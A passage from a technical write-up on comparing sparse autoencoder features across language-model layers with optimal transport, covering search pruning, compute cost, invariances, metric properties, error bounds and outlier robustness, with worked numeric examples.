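Centroid distance is a lower bound on transport distance, so the search can skip candidates without missing the best match. It sorts the sources in increasing order of centroid distance and computes transport distances in that order, keeping track of the smallest so far. It can stop once the next centroid distance is at least as large as this smallest value, because no remaining source can have a smaller transport distance.

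In the example, $k$ comes first, with a transport distance of 0.84. The centroid distance of $j$ is only 0.2, so $j$ could still be closer, and its transport distance is 0.4. If the next source has its centroid at 1.2, its centroid distance is 0.5, which is greater than 0.4, so the search can stop.

Stopping is also safe with the Sinkhorn algorithm if the program uses the plan's transport cost as the distance. This cost is never below the true minimum, so it can delay the stop but can't make the program skip a closer source. Some programs instead return the cost minus the entropy term, which can fall below the true minimum and make stopping unsafe.

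The tighter the bound, the more computation this saves. Kusner and colleagues found the centroid distance too loose to prune with, though useful for deciding which documents to try first. They pruned with a tighter bound, obtained by dropping one of the two sets of constraints. Without the constraints on how much mass each source point receives, the optimal plan sends all the mass at each target point to the nearest source point. Every plan that was valid in the original problem is still allowed, so the new minimum can't exceed the true distance. Dropping the other set of constraints instead gives a second lower bound, and the larger of the two is the relaxed bound.

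For $j$, the relaxed problem leaves the mass at 0 and 1 in place and moves 0.1 from 4 to 1, a distance of 3, which gives 0.3. The reverse direction gives 0, so the relaxed bound is 0.3. For $k$, the bound is 0.84, which equals the exact distance. Ranking the sources by the relaxed bound would therefore put $j$ first.

On some datasets, this bound let Kusner and colleagues prune up to 95% of documents. The exact search was typically two to five times as fast as computing every distance. The speedup for features could be quite different, because hidden states have many more dimensions than word embeddings and a feature distribution can have 500 points.

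#### What a fixed-size shortlist can miss

Cao and colleagues' algorithm stops after a set number of candidates, whatever their distances, so it can miss the best match. With a limit of 25, this can happen only if at least 25 other sources have centroids at least as close to the target's as the best match's centroid is. Because the distance between centroids is a lower bound on the transport distance, a best match with a transport distance of 0.4 has a centroid at most 0.4 from the target's, and so do all the sources that displaced it.

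A near copy of the target is therefore fairly safe, because 25 other centroids would have to fit into a very small region around the target's centroid. The risk is greater when even the best match is some distance away, as may often happen between distant layers, or when many centroids lie close together. Features that fire on a wide range of texts can cause this crowding, because their centroids all tend towards the average hidden state.

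If the smallest transport distance on the shortlist is no larger than the centroid distance of the first source left out, no omitted source can be closer. Checking this requires only the centroid distances, which the algorithm has already computed. If the check fails, the match may still be correct, but confirming that would require searching further.

### The cost of comparing every pair

If the source and target dictionaries each have 16,384 features, comparing every target with every source means solving about 268 million transport problems. This dictionary size is an assumption, roughly matching the SAE Match experiments, and not a figure from Cao and colleagues.

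Exact solvers would be too slow. For distributions with $n$ points each, their running time grows at least as fast as $n^3 \log n$. Cuturi noted in 2013 that computing a single distance could take more than a few seconds with a few hundred points. Even at one second per pair, comparing all the pairs would take eight and a half years.

Each round of the Sinkhorn algorithm takes time proportional to $n^2$, the number of entries in the cost matrix. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* that the total time to reach a given accuracy is also nearly proportional to $n^2$. Computing a distance with 500 points therefore takes about 25 times as long as with 100. Singh and colleagues computed about 13,700 distances per second with 100 points on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, which suggests about 550 per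 second with 500 points.

| Search | Transport problems | Time at 550 per second |
|---|---|---|
| every target, all sources | 268 million | 5.6 days |
| every target, 50 candidates each | 819,200 | 25 minutes |
| every target, 25 candidates each | 409,600 | 12 minutes |
| 100 targets, all sources | 1.6 million | 50 minutes |

These times are only a rough guide, because newer graphics cards are much faster but feature distributions require more work per pair. Singh and colleagues could use one cost matrix for all pairs because their words shared the same cluster centres, whereas each pair of features needs its own matrix of up to 250,000 distances between long vectors.

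Centroids are quick to compute and compare. According to *Linear-Complexity Relaxed Word Mover's Distance with GPU Acceleration* (2017), computing them takes time proportional to $nhm$ for $n$ distributions with $h$ points in $m$ dimensions, and comparing two sets of $n$ centroids takes time proportional to $n^2 m$. With 16,384 features and Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the comparison needs about 620 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second.

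For each pair of layers, Cao and colleagues had a language model judge the matches of 100 target features. At the estimated speed, comparing those 100 targets with every source feature would take less than an hour, so an experiment of that size could directly measure how often the shortlist omits the best match.

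## Which changes leave the distance unchanged, and is it a metric?

Multiplying all of a feature's activations by the same positive number doesn't change its transport distance to any other feature. Cao and colleagues prove this in two steps. Suppose every activation $a_i(t)$ becomes $\alpha\, a_i(t)$, with $\alpha > 0$. A position that had a higher activation than another still does, and ties remain ties, so the top $K$ positions are the same as before (as long as the program breaks ties by a fixed rule). In the weights, $\alpha$ cancels:

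$$\frac{\alpha\, a_i(t)}{\sum_{s \in I_i} \alpha\, a_i(s)} = \frac{a_i(t)}{\sum_{s \in I_i} a_i(s)} = w_{i,t}.$$

The points $z_t$ don't depend on the feature's activations. The feature distribution therefore stays the same, and so does its distance to every other feature, whatever the ground cost. The same argument applies to source features, and each feature can have its own $\alpha$.

In the running example, the target $i$ has activations 6, 3 and 1 at the points 0, 1 and 4. Multiplying them by 10 gives 60, 30 and 10, which sum to 100, so the weights are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distances to $j$ and $k$ are therefore still 0.4 and 0.84.

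### Why activation scales differ

Activations grow with the hidden states they are computed from. The length of the average hidden state rises from 35 to 379 through the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

Scales can also differ between two SAEs trained on the same layer. The reconstruction depends only on the product $a_i(x)\, d_i$, so an SAE can double a feature's activations and halve its decoder vector without changing its output. Suvorikova and colleagues remove this freedom by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 and its activations inversely. (TopK SAEs have less freedom, because features compete for a limited number of places and doubling one feature's activations can push out another.)

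### Decoder methods have a similar invariance

This property doesn't give transport an advantage over Feature Flow, which uses cosine similarity. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length, so dividing a decoder vector by $\alpha$ doesn't change it.

The folded vectors of SAE Match don't change either. Multiplying a feature's activations by $\alpha$ also multiplies its threshold by $\alpha$, while its decoder vector shrinks by the same factor. The folded vector becomes

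$$(\alpha\, \theta_i) \cdot \frac{d_i}{\alpha} = \theta_i\, d_i,$$

as before. In their own version of this baseline, Cao and colleagues use the feature's smallest positive activation in the corpus instead of the threshold. That activation also scales with $\alpha$, so the result is the same.

The methods differ when a feature's contribution really grows. If the activations and the threshold double from one layer to the next but the decoder vector stays the same, cosine similarity and the feature's transport weights don't change, while the folded vector doubles in length. Balagansky and colleagues consider this an advantage of folding, because matched features then make contributions of similar size to the reconstruction. This sensitivity to size is more likely to be a nuisance for a researcher who only wants to know whether two features respond to the same contexts.

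### Changes that do alter the weights

The proposition covers only multiplication. Adding a constant changes the weights, and this can happen when the two SAEs use different activation functions. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.5 passes on the values 6, 3 and 1 in full. A ReLU feature can fire at the same positions by subtracting 0.5 and setting negative results to zero, but its activations are then 5.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The weights become 0.65, 0.29 and 0.06, and the distance to $j$ falls from 0.4 to 0.32.

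Other increasing functions can even change the match. Suppose another source, $r$, has all its mass at 0. Its distance from $i$ is $0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 0.7$, so $j$ is closer. Squaring the activations of $i$ gives 36, 9 and 1, with weights 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The distance from $i$ is now 0.35 for $j$ and 0.28 for $r$, so $r$ becomes the match.

Any strictly increasing function preserves the ranking, so the top $K$ positions are the same in both cases. Giving all $K$ positions equal weight would therefore remove this sensitivity, but would also discard information about how strongly the feature fires at each position. Weighting by activation is a reasonable convention, though the theory gives no reason to prefer it to weighting by the square.

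### Moving, rotating and stretching the reference space

The source layer's hidden states affect the distance only through the source feature's activations. Any rotation or distortion of those hidden states leaves the distance unchanged if the SAE's activations stay the same.

The distance does depend on the target layer's hidden states, because they provide the points. Shifting them all by the same vector or rotating them together leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. Multiplying all their coordinates by 3 triples every transport distance but preserves the ranking of the candidates. Because the distances depend on scale, raw values from different target layers aren't comparable. A distance of 50 could be large at an early layer and small at a late one, so a fixed cut-off for accepting matches wouldn't carry over from one layer to another.

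Stretching a single coordinate can change which source feature is closest to a target. Suppose a target feature has all its mass at (0, 0), one source has all its mass at (2, 0), and another has all its mass at (0, 3). The first source is closer. If the first coordinate is doubled, that source moves to (4, 0) and the second source becomes the closer one. The coordinates of a hidden state have no natural units, so the ranking depends partly on how much each coordinate varies.

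For two contexts drawn independently, the average squared difference in one coordinate is twice that coordinate's variance. A coordinate with 40% of the total variance therefore accounts for 40% of the average squared distance. The same holds for any set of perpendicular directions, because rotation doesn't change distances.

### A few directions can dominate

In GPT-2, variance is spread extremely unevenly across directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted how many principal directions (the perpendicular directions with the most variance) it takes to cover a given share of the variance in the hidden states of English words.

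| Model and layer | Directions for 50% | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first | 37 | 402 |
| GPT-2 small, middle | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small, last | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, first | 216 | 1,129 |
| Gemma-2-2B, middle | 8 | 794 |
| Gemma-2-2B, last | 11 | 611 |

In the middle of GPT-2, one direction out of 768 holds at least 90% of the variance. The problem looks much milder in Gemma-2-2B, but the Gemma figures describe the residual stream. Cao and colleagues used the outputs of MLP blocks, where the variance could be spread more evenly or less evenly.

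*Model Internal Sleuthing* links the concentration to massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. Many of these occur at the first token of a text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all the tokens of a text gave almost any two words a cosine similarity of about 1.0, because one early token dominated the average. Massive activations are also hard to remove through training. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models that keep the vector used to predict the next token in a separate protected channel, and training recreated the first-token outlier inside that channel.

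If first tokens cause most of the variance, distances between ordinary contexts may be largely unaffected, but a little mass on first tokens can still determine which features are matched. Suppose that first-token states lie 3,000 units from all other states, which are about 100 apart. If one feature has 5% of its weight on first tokens and another has none, that 5% adds $0.05 \cdot 3{,}000 = 150$ to the transport distance, more than all the remaining mass could add. The effect in the experiments by Cao and colleagues is unknown. Their sequences have 128 tokens, so first tokens are rare, but a feature that activates mainly on them could still have many among its top 500 positions.

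Dropping the first token of every sequence would be a simple precaution, but it may not be enough for every model. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, computed the average difference between the hidden states of negated and affirmative sentences, measured at the verb or at the end of the sentence. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, a single coordinate carried 84% to 93% of the squared length of this difference. Setting it to zero lowered the average cosine similarity between languages from about 0.96 to between 0.64 and 0.67. Yet it had little effect on how well the vectors could add or remove negation in translations, changing the success rate by only about half a percentage point on average. They found no comparable coordinate in the Qwen and Llama models.

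#### Possible corrections

The simplest correction is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing distances. This is a special case of the Mahalanobis cost, $\|M(z - z')\|_2$, in which a matrix $M$ rescales or mixes the coordinates. Cao and colleagues analyse this cost in theory but use the plain Euclidean distance in their experiments. A drawback of rescaling is that it amplifies coordinates that barely vary and may hold mostly noise.

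Switching to the cosine cost would remove the effect of vector length. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) argues for using angles because Euclidean distance mixes a hidden state's direction, which is supposed to carry the meaning, with its intensity. But a dominant coordinate also affects angles. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), one coordinate accounts for 41% of GPT-2's variance, and the average cosine similarity between two random sentences is 0.996. Their average cosine cost is therefore only 0.004, which leaves little room to tell contexts apart. Removing the dominant directions improved cosine similarity so much that the alternatives tested had almost no advantage over it.

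The same imbalance affects the concatenated space that Cao and colleagues use for circuits. Squared distances add up across the layers, so layers whose states are more spread out contribute more. The figures for GPT-2 in *Attention Mean Fields* suggest a typical distance from the centre of about 28 at the first layer and 114 at the last. The last layer would then contribute roughly 16 times as much as the first to the squared distance.

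### A metric on distributions, a pseudometric on features

The transport distance is a metric on distributions when its ground cost is a metric, as Euclidean distance is. The exact transport distance in a fixed reference space is therefore symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

Two different features can still have a distance of zero, because the distance compares only their distributions. They might fire in the same proportions on the same contexts but have different decoder vectors, or they might differ only outside their top $K$ positions. For example, two Gemma features that each fire on 1% of tokens could agree on the top 500 positions and differ on more than 12,000 others. Even features that fire at different positions can have a distance of zero, because two texts that begin with the same tokens have the same hidden states at those tokens.

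The distance on features is a pseudometric, meaning that it meets all the conditions for a metric except that two different features can have a distance of zero. The only consequence for matching is that ties are possible.

Whether the distance satisfies the triangle inequality depends on the ground cost. Cosine cost violates it, as does squared Euclidean distance. For unit vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine cost of 0.29, while the direct move has a cost of 1. A search for the nearest source still works with either cost, because it doesn't use the triangle inequality. But a researcher can't add the distances from A to B and from B to C to get an upper bound on the distance from A to C.

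### No single metric across layers

Cao and colleagues use the target layer as the reference space, which makes the measure asymmetric. Suppose that a layer-12 feature fires only on context $s$ and a layer-25 feature fires only on context $t$. If the hidden states of $s$ and $t$ are 10 apart at layer 12 but 1 apart at layer 25, the distance between the features is 10 when layer 12 is the target and 1 when layer 25 is.

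Always using the later of the two layers would restore symmetry but not the triangle inequality. Suppose features at layers 1, 2 and 3 fire only on contexts $s$, $t$ and $u$ respectively. Suppose also that $s$ and $t$ are 1 apart at layer 2 but 10 apart at layer 3, and that $t$ and $u$ are 1 apart at layer 3. Then the first and second features are 1 apart, as are the second and third, so the triangle inequality would require the first and third to be at most 2 apart. But they are at least 9 apart, because $s$ and $u$ are at least 9 apart at layer 3.

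This doesn't matter for a single target, but a map of features from many layers needs a fixed reference space, such as one chosen layer or the concatenation of all of them.

### The Sinkhorn cost of a feature to itself

Suvorikova and colleagues note that the Sinkhorn algorithm's plan puts some mass in every cell of the table. Some mass therefore moves between different points even when the two distributions are identical, so the cost is greater than zero unless all the mass is at a single point.

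In the running example, the effect is large enough to change the match:

| Blurring $\varepsilon$ | $i$ to an exact copy of itself | $i$ to $j$ | $i$ to $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| very large | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

At $\varepsilon = 3$, a perfect copy of $i$ in the source dictionary would rank below $j$ as a match for $i$. With even more blurring, it would also rank below $k$. This happens because the copy's mass is more spread out than that of $j$ or $k$.

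A common correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each feature's cost to itself. Applied to the transport costs at $\varepsilon = 3$, it gives 0 for the copy, 0.14 for $j$ and 0.47 for $k$, which restores the right order.

The amount of blurring depends on the ratio $C_{ij}/\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 3 causes negligible blurring if typical ground costs are in the hundreds. As shown earlier, multiplying all coordinates of the reference space by the same number preserves the ranking of exact distances. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, however, this rescaling changes the blurring and can change the ranking of Sinkhorn costs. Setting $\varepsilon$ to a fixed fraction of the average ground cost at the target layer avoids the problem.

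## How far can the distance move when the data or the cost changes?

A researcher who measures the same pair of features twice may get different distances. A new corpus replaces all the contexts. Retraining an SAE changes its activations, so some token positions enter a feature's top $K$ and others drop out. Running the model at lower numerical precision shifts the hidden states slightly. The researcher may also use an approximate ground cost, and the Sinkhorn algorithm adds its own error. Cao and colleagues prove one theorem about changes to the distributions and another about changes to the cost. A short calculation bounds the solver's error.

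### When the distributions change

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the feature distributions of the target and the source, and let $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ be those distributions after the change. Let $\rho$ be the ordinary distance between points in the reference space. The Wasserstein distance $W_\rho(\mu, \tilde\mu)$ is a natural measure of how far the target's distribution has moved.

The theorem needs a ground cost $c$ that doesn't jump when a point moves a little. Cao and colleagues call a cost coordinate-wise Lipschitz if two constants, $L_x$ and $L_y$, limit how much it changes when one point moves from $u$ to $v$ and the other (a source point $y$ or a target point $x$) stays fixed:

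$$|c(u,y) - c(v,y)| \le L_x\, \rho(u,v), \qquad |c(x,u) - c(x,v)| \le L_y\, \rho(u,v).$$

Moving a target point by one unit then changes its cost to any source point by at most $L_x$, and moving a source point by one unit changes the cost by at most $L_y$. Under this condition,

$$|W_c(\mu,\nu) - W_c(\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu)| \le L_x W_\rho(\mu,\tilde\mu) + L_y W_\rho(\nu,\tilde\nu).$$

The proof joins three transport plans end to end:

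1. Take the cheapest plan from $\mu$ to $\tilde\mu$, the cheapest from $\tilde\mu$ to $\tilde\nu$ and the cheapest from $\tilde\nu$ to $\nu$. The outer two use the distance $\rho$ as their cost, and the middle one uses $c$.
2. Follow each bit of mass through all three. It starts at a point $z$ of $\mu$, passes through $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z'$, and ends at a point $z'$ of $\nu$. Ignoring the two stops in between leaves a valid plan from $\mu$ to $\nu$.
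3. By the Lipschitz condition, the direct cost $c(z,z')$ is at most $c(\tilde z, \tilde z') + L_x\,\rho(z,\tilde z) + L_y\,\rho(\tilde z', z')$.
4. Averaging over all the mass turns these three terms into $W_c(\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu)$, $L_x W_\rho(\mu,\tilde\mu)$ and $L_y W_\rho(\nu,\tilde\nu)$. The best plan from $\mu$ to $\nu$ costs no more than the joined one, so $W_c(\mu,\nu)$ is at most their sum.
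5. Swapping the old and new distributions gives the same bound in the other direction.

With the Euclidean cost, both constants are 1 and the theorem amounts to using the triangle inequality twice.

Small changes to the top $K$ therefore have little effect. If a position with a weight of 0.002 is replaced by one 100 units away with the same weight, the distribution moves by at most 0.2, so its distance to any source changes by at most 0.2. If rounding shifts every hidden state by at most 0.1 and leaves the weights alone, each distribution moves by at most 0.1, and the distance between them changes by at most 0.2.

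The bound can also be much larger than the actual change. Shifting all hidden states of the target layer by the same vector of length 10 moves both distributions by 10, so the bound is 20, but the distance between them stays the same. A new corpus is a harder case because two samples of contexts for the same feature may share no position, and in a space with many dimensions even similar contexts can lie far apart. Suppose each distribution moves by 80 when the corpus changes, and distances between features are around 100. The bound is then 160, which rules out almost nothing, although the real change may be small.

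For a retrained SAE, the theorem also assumes that the researcher knows which new feature corresponds to the old one. If the old feature has split in two or disappeared, there is no $\tilde\mu$ to compare it with.

### Constants for four ground costs

Cao and colleagues work out the constants for several costs. The table lists them for unprocessed hidden states with lengths between $r$ and $R$. For each cost, $L_x = L_y$, and the range is an upper limit on the cost between any two points.

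| Ground cost | Constant | Range | Constant divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $1$ | $2R$ | $1/(2R)$ |
| squared Euclidean | $4R$ | $4R^2$ | $1/R$ |
| Mahalanobis, with matrix $M$ | $\lVert M\rVert$ | $2R\,\lVert M\rVert$ | $1/(2R)$ |
| cosine | $2/r$ | $2$ | $1/r$ |

Here $\lVert M\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Doubling a cost doubles its constant without making the cost less reliable, so dividing the constant by the cost's range makes different costs easier to compare. On this scale, squared Euclidean distance is twice as sensitive as plain Euclidean distance.

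Cosine cost is sensitive to small movements when hidden states are close to zero. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but they are at right angles, so their cosine cost is 1. The same movement hardly changes the direction of a vector of length 100. The constant in the table can be halved from $2/r$ to $1/r$, because shrinking two vectors to length $r$ never increases the distance between them if both were at least that long. With either constant, a single very short hidden state makes the guarantee weak.

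The Mahalanobis row can understate sensitivity to noise, because the cancellation of $\lVert M\rVert$ relies on a range that the data may never reach. Suppose the first coordinate varies by 0.1 across contexts and the second by 100, and $M$ multiplies the first by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The table's range is then about 10,000, while the largest real cost is about 100. Relative to real costs, the method's sensitivity to noise in the first coordinate is about 100 times the value in the last column.

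An outlier distorts the last column for the Euclidean costs too. One hidden state of length 3,000 raises $R$ for the whole set and makes the normalised constant smaller, even though ordinary contexts are no more stable than before. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from normalised constants which cost is best for matching. They recommend comparing the possible change in the distance with the margin, the gap between the best and second-best source, because the ratio of the two doesn't depend on the units of the cost.

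### When the cost is only approximate

Suppose a program uses a cost $\tilde c$ that differs from the intended cost $c$ by at most $e$ for every pair of points in the two distributions. The transport distance then changes by at most $e$:

$$|W_c(\mu,\nu) - W_{\tilde c}(\mu,\nu)| \le e.$$

Every plan moves one unit of mass in total, so replacing $c$ with $\tilde c$ changes its total cost by at most $e$. An optimal plan for one cost therefore has a total cost at most $e$ higher under the other, so the two minimum costs differ by at most $e$.

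Dropping some directions of the reference space before computing distances can save time while introducing only a small error. For example, if different contexts remain at least 100 apart and the dropped part of each difference has length at most 10, then by Pythagoras each full distance exceeds the reduced one by at most $\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2} - 100 \approx 0.5$. Every transport distance computed from the reduced distances is then correct to within 0.5.

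Cao and colleagues describe the Euclidean cost as a primary limitation of their method because it treats the reference space as flat. They suggest instead deriving a learned cost from a flow-matching model, a generative model that learns a velocity at each point in space, but they haven't tested this. The theorem would help only if the learned cost were close to the intended cost on every pair of contexts, and there is no obvious way to check that because the intended cost is unknown.

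When the distributions and the cost both change, the two bounds add up.

### The error from the Sinkhorn algorithm

Neither theorem covers the solver. Let $\pi^\varepsilon$ be the plan that the Sinkhorn algorithm converges to and $\pi^*$ an exact optimal plan. The Sinkhorn plan minimises the transport cost minus $\varepsilon$ times the entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\log \pi_{pq}$, so

$$\text{cost}(\pi^\varepsilon) - \varepsilon H(\pi^\varepsilon) \le \text{cost}(\pi^*) - \varepsilon H(\pi^*).$$

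Rearranging shows that the extra cost is at most $\varepsilon\,[H(\pi^\varepsilon) - H(\pi^*)]$. The entropy of a plan is never more than the sum of the entropies of the two sets of weights, and never less than the larger of them. The difference in brackets is therefore at most the smaller of the two, which for $K$ points is at most $\log K$:

$$0 \le \text{cost}(\pi^\varepsilon) - \text{cost}(\pi^*) \le \varepsilon \log K.$$

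For $K = 500$, the Sinkhorn cost is too high by at most $6.2\,\varepsilon$.

In the running example, the source $j$ has two equal weights, so its entropy is 0.69. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound for $i$ and $j$ is 0.69, and the true error is 0.18. The source $k$ has a single point, so its entropy and error are both 0.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, although dimension does matter for continuous distributions. *Convergence rate of general entropic optimal transport costs* (2022) shows that in $d$ dimensions the minimum, with the entropy penalty included, can exceed the exact cost by about $\tfrac{d}{2}\,\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. With a few hundred points on each side, a researcher can use the simpler bound.

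A program also stops after a limited number of rounds, which *On the potential benefits of entropic regularization for smoothing Wasserstein estimators* (2022) counts as a separate error. The unfinished plan's row sums are slightly off, so its cost can fall below the exact distance. The stability theorem limits the shortfall. If the row sums are off by 0.001 in total and no two target points are more than 200 apart, correcting them moves at most 0.0005 of the mass over at most 200 units, so the cost is too low by at most 0.1.

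### Far outliers

The target $i$ in the running example has a tenth of its mass at position 4. If that point moves to 14, the distribution moves by $0.1 \cdot 10 = 1.0$. By the theorem, the distance to $j$ can then change by at most 1.0. It changes by exactly that much, rising from 0.4 to $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 13 = 1.4$, so no smaller constant would work for the Euclidean cost.

Moving the point to 1,004 would raise the distance to 100.4. The theorem limits the change only in proportion to how far the mass moves, so a small amount of mass that lies very far away can still change the distance a lot. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021) note in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* that a Wasserstein distance grows without limit as an outlier moves away, however little mass it has. Cao and colleagues call their distance robust to perturbations, which is true only in the sense that the theorem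 sets this proportional limit.

Squaring the distances makes the transport cost more sensitive to outliers. With squared distances, the transport cost from $i$ to $j$ rises from 1.0 to 17 when the point moves from 4 to 14. *Robust Wasserstein barycenter* (2026) likewise describes the 1-Wasserstein distance, which uses unsquared distances, as less sensitive to outliers than the 2-Wasserstein distance.

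An outlier in the target often affects the distances more than the match. When $i$'s point moves to 14, its distance to $k$ also rises by 1.0, from 0.84 to 1.84, and $j$ remains the closest source. A far point is about equally far from every ordinary source, so it adds roughly the same amount to each distance. An outlier in one source affects only that source's distance, so it can change the match more easily. If a tenth of $j$'s mass moves from 1 to 14 and $i$ is unchanged, the distance from $i$ to $j$ becomes 1.1, and $k$, at 0.84, becomes the match.

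### Capping the cost

The simplest remedy is to cap the ground cost, so that moving a unit of mass never costs more than a fixed amount. Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, prove that this is equivalent to letting the solver change one of the distributions for a fixed price per unit of mass. It does so only where transport would cost more than the price. With a cap of 5, the example becomes:

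| Change | $i$ to $j$ | $i$ to $k$ | $i$ to $j$, capped | $i$ to $k$, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| a tenth of $i$ moves from 4 to 14 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| a tenth of $j$ moves from 1 to 14 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

With the cap, $j$ is again the match in the last row. The capped distances in the table would stay the same if the outlier moved further away.

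La Vecchia and Liu (2025), in *E-ROBOT*, combine the cap with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which is as vulnerable to outliers as exact transport because it uses the same unbounded cost. This only requires replacing each entry of the cost matrix that exceeds the cap with the cap itself. With exact transport, the capped distance is still a metric if the original cost is one. By the triangle inequality, changing a share $s$ of a feature's mass then changes its distance to any other feature by at most $s$ times the cap. In a statistical test with 50 samples from heavy-tailed distributions in 50 dimensions, La Vecchia and Liu's version detected differences more reliably than the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

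In the earlier example of massive activations, 5% of a feature's weight on first tokens added 150 to its distance. Capping the cost at 200 would reduce that to 10, but a cap of 50 would be too low. Ordinary contexts in that example are about 100 apart, so every pair of different contexts would cost 50, and the distance would measure only how much two features overlap.

### Leaving mass behind

Another approach doesn't require all the mass to move. Nietert and colleagues let the solver delete up to a fixed fraction of each distribution and rescale what remains. If it can delete up to a tenth, the distance from $i$ is 0.11 to $j$ and 0.57 to $k$ in all three rows of the table. This version is no longer a metric. Nietert and colleagues also prove that if outliers make up a fraction $\eta$ of the data and the clean distributions have a typical spread of $M$, no method can guarantee an error much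 smaller than $M\sqrt{\eta}$ for the 1-Wasserstein distance. With 1% outliers, that is about a tenth of the spread.

Unbalanced transport is more flexible. It penalizes differences between the plan's row and column sums and the weights, so the solver drops mass only when the transport cost would exceed the penalty. *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Transport Problems* (2016) extends the Sinkhorn algorithm to this problem, so the search needn't be much slower. Partial transport instead moves only a set share of the mass. Mukherjee and colleagues object that this discards mass even when there are no outliers.

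Discounting distant mass makes sense when the distant points are mostly errors, but in a feature distribution they may be part of the meaning. If a feature puts 90% of its weight on French cities and 10% on closing brackets, a method allowed to delete 10% of the mass could match it perfectly with a feature that fires only on French cities. Capping the cost is less drastic, and Mukherjee and colleagues show how to identify the outliers in the transport plan as the mass that moves at a cost above the cap. A researcher could check the contexts behind that mass to decide whether they are noise or a second meaning.

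## When does the nearest feature turn out to be the true match?

An error in the distances matters for matching only if it changes which source is closest to the target. Cao and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the errors are small compared with the margin. Let $\hat D(i,j)$ be the distance between target $i$ and source $j$ computed from a finite corpus, and let $D(i,j)$ be the distance that the same method would give with unlimited data. The true match $j^*$ is the source with the smallest $D(i,j)$. The margin is how much further away the next-closest source is:

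$$\Delta = \min_{j \ne j^*} D(i,j) - D(i,j^*).$$

If every computed distance is wrong by at most $e$, and $\Delta > 2e$, then $j^*$ also has the smallest computed distance. The proof takes one line. For any other source $j$,

$$\hat D(i,j) \;\ge\; D(i,j) - e \;\ge\; D(i,j^*) + \Delta - e \;\ge\; \hat D(i,j^*) + \Delta - 2e,$$

and $\Delta - 2e$ is positive. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the true match looks too far away by $e$ and a competitor looks too close by $e$.

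In the running example, the target $i$ is 0.40 from $j$ and 0.84 from $k$. The margin is 0.44, so $j$ stays the match if each distance is off by less than 0.22. If the distance to $j$ came out 0.23 too high and the distance to $k$ 0.23 too low, the computed distances would be 0.63 and 0.61, and $k$ would become the match.

### A match can survive larger errors

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because only the difference between the two errors can change the ranking. Moving the outlier in $i$ from position 4 to 14 changed both distances by 1.0, far more than 0.22, but $j$ remained the match.

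The condition is also strict because $e$ is the largest error over all sources. If the distance to one rare source is wrong by 50, then $e$ is at least 50, even if that source is 500 away from the target and could never become the match. The same proof gives a finer condition under which the match is safe if each competitor is farther from the target than the true match by more than the sum of the errors in their two distances.

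The theorem uses the margin under unlimited data, which nobody knows. But the proof still works with $D$ and $\hat D$ swapped, so if the computed margin is greater than $2e$, the computed match is the true one. Using this version requires a value for $e$ and assurance that no source left off the shortlist could be closer.

### Adding up the errors

The stability bounds provide such a value. Suppose sampling has moved the target's distribution by at most 0.05 and each source's by at most 0.08, and an approximate ground cost is off by at most 0.04. With the Euclidean cost, each distance is wrong by at most 0.17, so $j$ is still the match. Cao and colleagues' general condition is

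$$\Delta > 2 \max_j \big[ L_x W_\rho(\mu_i, \hat\mu_i) + L_y W_\rho(\nu_j, \hat\nu_j) + e_{ij} \big].$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\nu_j$ are the distributions estimated from the corpus, and $e_{ij}$ is the largest error in the ground cost between their points.

This condition leaves out the Sinkhorn algorithm's error. Once the algorithm has converged, that error can only raise a distance, so an excess of $s$ reduces the margin by at most $s$, not $2s$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the excess for $j$ was 0.18, which is too small to change the match on its own. If it stayed at 0.18 with the errors above added, the total would be $2 \cdot 0.17 + 0.18 = 0.52$, which exceeds the margin, so the guarantee would fail.

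The guarantee holds only if the ratio of the possible error to the margin, which Cao and colleagues use to compare ground costs, is below one half. Squaring the distances in the running example gives transport costs of 1.00 for $j$ and 1.41 for $k$, so the margin is 0.41, close to the Euclidean margin of 0.44. But when two points are up to 4 apart, moving one of them by one unit can change the squared cost by as much as 8. If the distributions move by 0.05 in total, the ratio is $0.05/0.44 = 0.11$ for the Euclidean cost and $8 \cdot 0.05/0.41 = 0.98$ for the squared cost, so only the Euclidean match is guaranteed.

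### What "true match" means

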